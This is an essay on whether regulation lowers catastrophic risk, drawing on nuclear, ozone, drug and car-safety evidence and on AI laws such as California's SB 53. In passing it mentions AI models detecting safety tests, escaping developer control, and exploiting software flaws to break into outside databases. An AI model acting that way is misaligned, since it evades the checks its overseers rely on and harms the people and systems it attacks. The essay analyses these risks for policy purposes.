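# Does Regulation Reduce Catastrophic Risk from New Technologies?

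## How a rule is supposed to lower the chance of a disaster

Governments regulate new technologies partly to prevent accidents too large to put right afterwards, such as a reactor meltdown, the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory, or a cyberattack by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody is controlling. The means range from licences and lawsuits to promises that companies make at a government's request. All of them lower risk by changing the behaviour of the developer, the organisation that builds or operates the technology. A developer may respond to a rule by operating more safely. It may also do the paperwork and little else, take more risk in a part of the business that the rule doesn't cover, or move the work to another country. Whether regulation makes catastrophe less likely is therefore a question for evidence, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

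The economic argument for regulating risk usually starts from externalities, which here means harms that fall on people other than those who decide how much risk to take. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017) gives the standard example of a polluter who weighs direct costs and profits but ignores the neighbours' health bills, and so produces too much. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. Such a tax suits smoke, which inspectors can measure as it leaves the chimney, but it suits a nuclear meltdown much less well, because the harm may never happen and nobody knows in advance how large it would be.

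Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event whose harm far exceeds what the responsible organisation could repay. Other definitions consider only the size of the damage. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law covers only certain kinds of incident, including expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control. The largest AI companies could pay a billion dollars, but not the damages from a pandemic. Once a company has lost all its assets, further damage costs it nothing, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

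Customers sometimes push companies to be more careful, because people stop buying products they know are dangerous. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that markets give companies little or no reason to be careful when the victims are people who do no business with them. Most of the people harmed by BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 had played no part in the drilling.

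### The chain from rule to risk

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in *Building Better Compliance*, describes effective regulation as three steps. A government adopts rules and enforces them, companies change their behaviour, and the changed behaviour improves conditions in the world. For catastrophic risk it helps to cut the chain a little finer. A rule lowers the chance of disaster if:

1. it covers the dangerous activity;
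2. developers comply with it;
3. the safeguard it requires works;
4. developers do not take back the gain by running more risk;
5. the work does not move somewhere worse.

Rules can easily fail to cover new technologies because legislators write for the ones that already exist. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, observe that the European Union's first proposal for its AI Act, in early 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Numerical thresholds also become outdated. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's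 Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. California's legislators foresaw the problem and required a state department to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definition of the models it covers.

Compliance is patchy even where the law is old and clear. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities to see whether they followed three important rules. According to Coglianese, about 35% were breaking the hazardous waste rule and slightly more than 60% were breaking the water pollution rule. Some of those violations were presumably trivial, and a regulator may do better watching five laboratories than watching thousands of factories. But a rule does not guarantee compliance, and a company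 can comply with a rule's wording without serving its purpose.

Then the safeguard itself has to work against the hazard in question. Early motoring laws in Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators had borrowed this remedy from a danger they already knew, the runaway horse. A car at walking pace hits fewer people, but it also loses most of its usefulness, and pedestrians learned nothing from the rule about living with fast cars.

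Developers may also take more risks when a working safeguard makes those risks less dangerous, which is called offsetting behaviour. A driver with better brakes, for example, can follow the next car more closely.

The remaining way to lose the benefit is displacement, in which restricted work moves to places, organisations or forms that the rule does not cover. Work can move to another country, but it can also change form within the same company. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model handles text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write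 code and solve scientific problems. If the limit covered only loss, a developer could shift effort to the second stage without exceeding it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology carries a 1% chance of disaster each year and that this risk is spread evenly across the activity. A new rule covers 60% of the activity, and 80% of the covered activity complies. The required safeguard halves the risk where it is used, but developers offset a quarter of that reduction by taking more risk.

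| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that adopts the safeguard | 60% × 80% | 48% of all activity |
| Cut in total risk before offsetting | 48% × 50% | 24% |
| Cut in total risk after offsetting | 24% × 75% | 18% |
| New yearly chance of disaster | 1% × (1 − 0.18) | 0.82% |

Although the safeguard halves the danger where it is used, the public's risk falls by less than a fifth. Because the terms multiply, perfecting only one of them has a limited effect. With everything else the same, a safeguard that removed the hazard entirely wherever developers used it would still leave the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.64%. Extending the rule to all of the activity, with the ordinary safeguard, would leave it at 0.70%.

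Now suppose a sixth of the covered work, or 10% of all work, moves to places where the same work is three times as dangerous. Half of all work stays under the rule. Compliers and non-compliers leave at the same rate, so four-fifths of that half still complies. The safeguard alone would halve the danger of each unit of complying work, but offsetting gives back a quarter of that improvement, leaving 62.5% of the original danger.

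| Part of the activity | Share of total | Danger compared with before | Contribution to yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never covered | 40% | × 1 | 0.40% |
| Covered and complying | 40% | × 0.625 | 0.25% |
| Covered and not complying | 10% | × 1 | 0.10% |
| Moved away | 10% | × 3 | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.05% |

The rule has made disaster slightly more likely than it was without the rule, even though most of the covered work has stayed put and adopted an effective safeguard. This result depends heavily on the new places being three times as dangerous as the old ones. If they were equally dangerous, the total would be 0.85%, and the rule would still be well worth having. The rule breaks even when the new places are two and a half times as dangerous. Knowing that some work has moved therefore tells us very little about whether the rule reduces risk, unless we also know how much moved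 and what conditions it moved to.

### The instruments

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that a rule requires a named party to meet, for example by putting a containment building around a reactor. The regulator decides what safeguard is good enough, so the benefit depends on the regulator being right.

Licensing requires developers to get permission before starting, while a ban denies it to everyone. Licensing mainly improves compliance, because the regulator can check the precautions before the danger exists. A ban aims to reduce the dangerous activity itself, so it is most vulnerable to gaps in coverage and to displacement. Both also influence how the technology develops. Bryan and Teodoridis recount that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and that the world's nuclear industry then settled on light water reactors,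 a design that even contemporaries did not consider the most promising for safety or efficiency.

Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. It influences which precautions the developer chooses without an official having to specify any, and it discourages offsetting because the developer must pay however the accident happened. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared the weaknesses of liability and regulation. Regulators know too little about the risk to set the right standard, and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. In the model, using both together is generally better than relying on either alone.

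Compulsory insurance replaces a possible future bill with a certain premium now. Insurers can influence compliance and offsetting by charging careless clients more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover them. Insurance also gives clients less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard, so the insurer's efforts have to outweigh that effect. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can do this particularly well for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, if the mandate is carefully designed. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

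Disclosure and incident reporting reveal whether companies comply and, over time, show regulators where the rules are too narrow. Under SB 53, frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, so each company largely chooses the safeguards that the state then enforces.

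Voluntary pledges can address any link in the chain, but they cover only those who sign, and the penalty for breaking one is mostly embarrassment. In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

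### Learning from accidents that hardly ever happen

Regulators can improve much ordinary safety regulation by counting accidents. If a country has 10,000 serious car crashes a year and a new brake standard is meant to prevent a tenth of them, officials can see within a year or two whether crashes have fallen, and revise the standard if they haven't. Officials also use such figures in cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a rule with the value of the harm it prevents. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, finds that this method plays a substantial role in American policy on car safety and air quality but has largely not been applied to catastrophic risk. Livermore attributes this more to government procedure than to any flaw in the method. Better procedure would help, but analysts would still need a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

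Experience provides very little evidence of whether a rule is working. In the worked example, the successful rule stretches the average wait for a disaster from 100 years to about 122. The chance of seeing no disaster over any twenty years is about 82% without the rule, 85% with it, and 81% in the version where the rule backfires, so people should expect two decades without a disaster in all three cases. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make the same point about terrorism. If security measures had cut the risk of another attack like that of 11 September 2001 from 10% to 5% over the following decade, they argue, that would have been a major accomplishment, and no one would have known. They add that politicians have little reason to spend effort on a success that voters cannot see.

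Past disasters are a poor guide to the size of the next one. The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled an estimated 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, and Deepwater Horizon spilled nearly twenty times as much. For some technologies, waiting for enough disasters to learn from would be catastrophic.

Regulators therefore measure what they can count. Coglianese complains that even in ordinary regulation they tend to count rules, audits and fines, which measure the regulator's activity rather than anyone's safety. Better outcomes do not prove that regulation worked either, since they may have other causes. American air has become much cleaner over fifty years, but part of the improvement came from many polluting industries moving overseas for cheaper labour, not from environmental law. Rare disasters happen too seldom to show even an ambiguous trend, so the evidence has to come from earlier links in the causal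 chain, tests of safeguards, and minor failures that might have become major ones.

Some people conclude from this evidence that regulation lowers catastrophic risk because it makes developers protect outsiders by taking precautions they would otherwise skip. Others think it changes behaviour without making disaster less likely, because developers comply only on paper or offset the safety gain, while officials guard against the wrong danger. Still others think the result depends on whom a rule covers and what it leaves unregulated. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a weak rule only on the companies that adapt an AI system can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both those companies and the system's creators increase it.

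## The case that regulation lowers catastrophic risk

People who think regulation makes disaster less likely usually start with externalities. They argue that developers take too much risk because they keep the profit from a risky product but bear little of the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $10 billion expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a new system, and that the release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $500 billion.

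| | For the company | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the release | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss from an accident | 1% × $10 billion = $0.1 billion | 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion |
| Net result | $0.9 billion gain | $4 billion loss |
| Value of a safeguard that halves the chance | $0.05 billion | $2.5 billion |

The table leaves out the benefit to customers, which might be large enough to justify the release. But the company still has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on a precaution worth $2.5 billion to society as a whole, and a law requiring the precaution would correct that. The company undervalues safety fifty-fold because the harm is fifty times its assets. That ratio is the same whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 0.01%, so a regulator can tell that the company undervalues safety without knowing the probability. The regulator does need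 the probability to work out how much the company should spend, which is harder.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two rivals are deciding whether to delay a product for three months of testing. If only one tests, it loses three months of sales to the other. A law that requires all competitors to test removes this disadvantage, which explains why companies sometimes ask for regulation of their own industry.

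### Rivals whom the rule does not bind

A national law doesn't bind foreign companies, and this has become a leading argument against AI safety rules. Opponents of the rules say that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will overtake them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules now to win the race and plan to fix the problems later. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and winning the race adds more security than careless deployment destroys.

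On the first point, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The gap shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure at the time and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that this happened because AI know-how spreads quickly, as models become cheaper to train, developers publish them openly, and researchers change jobs. If so, a country that gives up its safety rules would be accepting lasting danger in return for a few months' lead. But gaps in test scores tend to shrink when both competitors approach the top of the scale, so the figures probably overstate how fast China caught up.

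The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Two-thirds of the companies in a pilot of the US government's voluntary AI risk framework reported that it streamlined their internal reviews. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised about 15% more funding. But a voluntary framework is very different from a binding limit, and start-ups that volunteer for supervision may be unusually good at raising money. Abiri also points out that China regulates its own AI companies, and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. This example shows that Chinese developers do face rules, but it also counts against the claim that rules don't slow companies down.

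Much of the argument therefore depends on Abiri's third point, which is that racing without safeguards spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to the adversaries the race is meant to hold off, and makes it more likely that someone deploys a system nobody can control. A person who believes that even a six-month lead would decide the contest could accept all of Abiri's figures and still oppose the rules. Abiri acknowledges that the value of a short lead depends on what a country could do with it.

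### What weak rules can build

Many AI safety laws require so little of developers that it isn't obvious how they would prevent a catastrophe. Some of their supporters agree, and want an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can show that it is safe. They back the mild laws partly because these create things that a strict law would need. A government can't enforce a limit on advanced AI without knowing who is able to build it, which requires monitoring developers or their hardware. If a standards body already exists, officials can give it more powers later. And if developers have to publish safety tests and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to hear about an alarming failure while there is still time to respond.

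These supporters concede that campaigning for a weak law takes time that could go into a strong one, although publicly endorsing an existing bill takes almost no effort. They also concede that politicians who have passed a mild law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and that rules can delay useful technology as well as dangerous technology. Companies say that regulation hinders them from setting better rules themselves, but the supporters doubt this, given the companies' record.

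Individual measures have their own problems. A company that must follow its published safety framework has a reason to write a weak one. Safety tests lose much of their value if a model can detect a test, and they give developers a score to aim at. Incident reporting helps only if a warning incident happens before the catastrophe and someone notices it. It is also unclear whether small laws lead to large ones. Historically, some have and some have not, and psychologists have found mixed results on whether agreeing to a small request makes people agree to a bigger one. Supporters themselves conclude that weak rules are worth having but that strong ones would be much better.

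*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a more optimistic account of the same idea. It describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose their reasons. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

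Ziosi argues that waiting has become harder to defend because some dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed in 2025 have since become real. AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. But California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure serious incidents are reported to it. Until it does, its approach relies more on trust than on verification. The approach also assumes that evidence will arrive early enough to act on. That may not hold if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, a possibility the report itself raises.

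### Acting before anyone can calculate the risk

Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, but some opponents of AI regulation say they shouldn't restrict a technology over a danger that nobody can quantify. *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists, argues that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would rule out a large part of existing law.

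Tokson also argues that estimates of AI risk have some basis. Forecasters can break an extinction scenario into parts and look for precedents for each: machines overtaking humans at particular tasks, AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, and capable species wiping out less capable ones. They then multiply the probabilities. If someone put the chance of superhuman AI at 50%, the chance that its goals would conflict with ours at 40%, and the chance that the conflict would end in extinction at 50%, the total would be 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, and small changes in them add up. Halving all three would lower the total to 1.25%, while doubling them would raise it to 80%. Still, a government that would act on a 1% chance of extinction doesn't need to know where in that range the true probability lies.

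For choices like this, Tokson recommends "maximin", choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Applying maximin to every imaginable danger would paralyse a society, so Tokson reserves it for catastrophes with a more than trivial chance of happening. Even then, it gives a clear answer only if the regulation could not itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who fears that safety rules would hand control of AI to a hostile government will think the regulation could, so the disagreement is again about Abiri's third point.

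### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest historical example for this side is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans, foam packaging and cleaning solvents. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States stopped using them in spray cans in 1978, and world production dipped. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that production was rising again by the early 1980s. In 1985 the world made about a million tonnes, some 70% of it outside the United States, where American law did not apply.

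Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the original terms froze CFC production at 1986 levels, then cut consumption by 20% by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999. Falkner (2005) calls this a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. But the treaty also required its members to review their controls against the latest science at least every four years, starting in 1990. They tightened it in London in 1990, Copenhagen in 1992 and Vienna in 1995, turning the limit into a phase-out. Every country has now ratified it. In this case at least, a weak rule led to a strong one, although the scientific findings were becoming more worrying over the same years and would have pushed governments toward stricter controls anyway.

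The chemical company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, changed sides on CFC regulation. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had wanted regulation to wait for research because any damage to the ozone layer would be gradual and the scientific answers would come fairly soon. Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* adds that the company suspended its research into alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, when regulation no longer looked likely. Smith (1998) says DuPont changed its position in 1986 and then lobbied for a quick and binding agreement, and later for deeper cuts. Greenpeace disputes this and says the company campaigned against effective controls even after the treaty was in place. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, citing a new report from a panel of scientists that NASA had assembled.

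Maxwell (1997) attributes the shape of the treaty partly to DuPont's pursuit of its own economic interests, along with alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of regulation in the United States. This fits the common-rule argument well, because American law alone would have restricted DuPont while leaving its foreign competitors free to sell CFCs, and a treaty restricted them all. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described DuPont as the leader in developing substitutes, in a market worth $2.7 billion a year. If Greenpeace is right about the suspended research, DuPont invested in safer products when it expected regulation and stopped when it didn't.

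The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. Chlorine takes much longer to clear because some CFCs stay in the air for more than a century. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review by about 230 scientists for the treaty's members, found that by 2020 the amount of chlorine entering the upper atmosphere had fallen 11.5% from its 1993 peak. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world.

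The treaty's effect is harder to see in ozone than in chlorine, because ozone is a noisier measure. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US government's atmospheric science agency, attributes that size to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds, and estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the harmful chemicals as in 2000. Outside the polar regions, ozone rose by about 0.3% a decade between 1996 and 2020, with a margin of error at least as large, so three decades after the treaty its effect was only faintly visible in the global ozone figures.

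### Catching a violation

The chlorine measurements also let scientists catch cheating. Monitoring stations record how much of each gas is in the air, and chemists know how fast it breaks down, so they can calculate how much people released. If the atmosphere holds 1,000 tonnes of a gas, natural processes destroy 20 tonnes over the next year, and 985 tonnes remain at the end of it, people emitted five tonnes that year. Scientists can then compare that figure with the emissions governments reported.

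In 2018 this method revealed emissions of CFC-11 that no government had declared. They had begun after 2012, and scientists traced at least half of them to eastern China. Axios' *UN report* (2023) identifies the main source as factories in the country's northeast. Global emissions then fell quickly to about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, which suggests that most of the unexpected releases had stopped. Eastern China accounts for 60% (±30 percentage points) of the decrease. NOAA's assessment estimates that the episode will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years.

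This is about as good as treaty enforcement gets, and it still had large gaps. Nobody noticed the violation for several years. The monitoring network covers some regions so thinly that scientists can't say whether all the illegal production has ended, and in November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new stations. Air measurements implied that 2019 emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty has covered since 2016, were 17,200 tonnes, nearly eight times the estimate based on official reports and industry data.

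A legal exemption in the treaty may do more damage than the cheating did. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates the typical leak at 3.6% and finds that the use is growing. It projects that these emissions will delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about seven years if nothing changes.

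### Why ozone was easier

Critics of the comparison say ozone was an unusually easy problem, with few producers, ready substitutes and emissions that anyone with the right instruments could measure. But substitutes were ready for only some uses. DuPont had already introduced replacements for foam packaging and for cleaning electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, but in 1988 the industry thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away. Governments set limits before those alternatives were ready, which gave companies a reason to finish the research.

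Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also comes from a small number of companies. But anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them for almost nothing, whereas a factory has to make every tonne of CFCs. Abiri notes that developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023, and that one of Meta's models leaked that year. Finding a safe substitute is an even harder problem. A refrigerator works well with another coolant, but much of what makes an advanced AI system dangerous is the general ability that customers pay for, and nobody yet knows how to supply that ability with a guarantee of safety. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed that developers can advance the frontier while staying below a legal threshold.

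Biological research lacks most of these advantages too. Many laboratories can work with dangerous pathogens, they need far less equipment than a chemical plant, and an escaped virus may go undetected until people fall ill. Nuclear power has more of the advantages, since reactors are few and large and utilities can generate electricity in other ways. Inspectors can also measure any radiation that a reactor releases, but they can learn little about the chance of a meltdown from low readings during normal operation.

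Ozone depletion also differed from a risk such as a nuclear meltdown because the harm was already under way and grew with every tonne released, so cutting production was bound to reduce it. A meltdown may never happen, and a required safeguard may or may not make it less likely. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a common rule can get competing companies to give up a profitable product, but weaker evidence that regulators can pick the right precaution against a disaster nobody has seen. The damage to the ozone layer also built up slowly, so members had decades to strengthen a treaty that began too weak. Several years of undetected CFC-11 production will delay the layer's recovery by a few years at most, whereas a single escape during several years of undetected work on a pandemic virus could kill millions of people.

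## The case that regulation changes behaviour without making disaster less likely

People who doubt that regulation prevents disasters mostly accept that it changes what companies do, as the Montreal Protocol did, but they doubt that the new behaviour is safer. Someone with better protection may take more risk, and a company's safety staff may spend their time on whatever regulators measure. Regulators may also care more about the industry, or the next election, than about a disaster that will probably happen after they have left office. The evidence is best for the worry about risk-taking, because researchers have studied it in drivers, whose crashes are frequent enough to analyse statistically.

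### Drivers who feel safer

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that without this equipment about 20% more people would die on the roads each year. Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that such studies overstated the benefit because they assumed people would drive as before. Drivers weigh the time saved by going faster against the chance of getting hurt. Belts and padding make a crash less harmful, so drivers may choose to go faster. Economic theory can't predict how much faster, and in principle a driver could speed up enough to be in greater danger than before.

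Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He related death rates in the years before regulation to factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, then projected that relationship forward. Total deaths were about the same as projected. Fewer car occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. One would expect this pattern if drivers were better protected and taking more risks.

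A bad projection might also produce this pattern. About 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, so a 5% error would create or hide 2,500 deaths. Motorcycling was also booming, for reasons largely unrelated to car safety standards. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data and rejected the conclusion, citing evidence Peltzman had left out that the standards reduced deaths. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to the model changed the result, and estimated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

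In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the original study "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate today would have to redo. But he added that critics accept the basic idea of an offsetting response and dispute only its size, which fairly describes the debate since.

### Airbags, brakes and belts

National totals don't show who bought the safer cars. If careful drivers buy airbags first, researchers may credit airbags with preventing accidents that those drivers would have avoided anyway. To address this, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were still spreading. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. The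 researchers modelled the choice of car and the chance of an accident together. They used insurance discounts and experience with earlier cars to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the kind of person who buys it.

Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the equipment. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

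Their numbers are much less decisive than that, and are consistent with both complete offsetting and none. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The usual 95% range therefore runs from a cut of nearly 70% to an increase of nearly 30%. It is this wide because the original sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injuries or worse. The paper also gives the engineering forecast for the cut in injuries as 20% in one part and as much as 40% in another. On the lower forecast, the best estimate shows no offsetting. Airbags can't prevent a collision, so if their owners drove more recklessly, they should have had more collisions. The estimate pointed towards fewer, though it wasn't statistically significant either.

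Seat belt laws offer a better test because American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a law in the same year. Cohen and Einav made this comparison for 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. But they found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who get no protection from a driver's belt but would be in more danger if belts made drivers more reckless.

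*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9% fall in deaths among car occupants. Most versions of the analysis again showed no increase in deaths among people outside the car, but when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more such deaths in states that had toughened an existing law.

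Winston still thinks the field underrates offsetting. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and studies of crashed cars find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole populations find a reduction of about 10%. They blame the gap on methods that consider only crashes, which miss both the crashes that careful people avoid and the ones that protected people cause.

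Much of that gap may exist because many people still don't wear a belt when the law requires it. Cohen and Einav found that the stricter kind of law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, from an average of around 30% in states without a law. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45% and nobody drives differently, that increase should reduce occupant deaths by about 11%. Anderson and colleagues measured a fall of 5 to 9%, so between a fifth and a little over half of the expected benefit is missing. Some of it is probably missing because drivers take more risks when belted. Some may be missing because the people most likely to obey a belt law are cautious and already have fewer crashes in which a belt could help.

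So drivers probably cancel some of the benefit of a safeguard, perhaps as much as half in some cases, but seldom all of it. The quarter assumed in the worked example at the start is within that range. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. If offsetting had cancelled half of that benefit, the technologies would still have saved more than 300,000 lives.

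### Do companies behave like drivers?

A seat belt protects the driver, who chooses the speed, whereas a reactor's containment building mostly protects the neighbours. The building gives the operator a reason to take more risk only if the operator would otherwise have to pay for the neighbours' losses. In the earlier example, a company worth $10 billion has a product that might cause a $500 billion accident. A safeguard that limits the damage to $250 billion would greatly benefit the public, but the company would lose its $10 billion either way, so it has no new reason to be reckless. The judgment-proof problem, which makes companies careless about catastrophes, therefore also weakens their motive to offset safeguards by taking more risk.

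That reasoning assumes that a company compares profits with expected losses. Many organisations instead work to a level of risk that their managers, customers or regulators will tolerate. If an AI developer would release any model whose chance of helping a terrorist seems below some limit, a better safeguard allows it to release a more capable model at the same limit. The extra capability would then completely offset the safeguard's benefit, even if nobody at the company became more careless.

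Competition may have the same effect. The free-market Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, which made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race went up. Winston and colleagues cite research in which taxi drivers with antilock brakes left less space behind the car in front. Racing and taxi drivers earn money by going faster, so they resemble companies more than commuters do. The restraint protected the racing drivers, but it does nothing for anyone outside the car, so the extra accidents are the worrying part of the result for catastrophic risk.

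I know of no good substitute for measuring this in companies directly.

Studies of drivers make it plausible that developers partly offset the benefits of safety rules, but we can't use them to estimate how much a reactor operator or an AI company would do so. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule can lower safety, which shows that AI developers could respond this way but not how common that response is.

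### Safety work aimed at the wrong danger

A rule can also waste effort without anyone taking more risk. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the drug thalidomide caused severe limb defects in babies, mainly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. But as the Fraser Institute points out, thalidomide did work, relieving morning sickness very well. The problem was that it wasn't safe, and American regulators could already refuse a drug for that reason.

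Peltzman studied this law too, and estimated that approvals fell to 16 new drugs a year, compared with about 40 if the earlier trend had continued. At most 10% of the drugs on sale before the law had been ineffective, and the law may have halved that share. On these figures, patients lost many useful drugs for a small improvement in quality. The estimate depends on projecting an old trend forward, as the car study did. Trials of whether a drug works also reveal some of its side effects, so the law may have done more for safety than its wording suggests. But the law is still a good example of politicians responding to a disaster by regulating something else.

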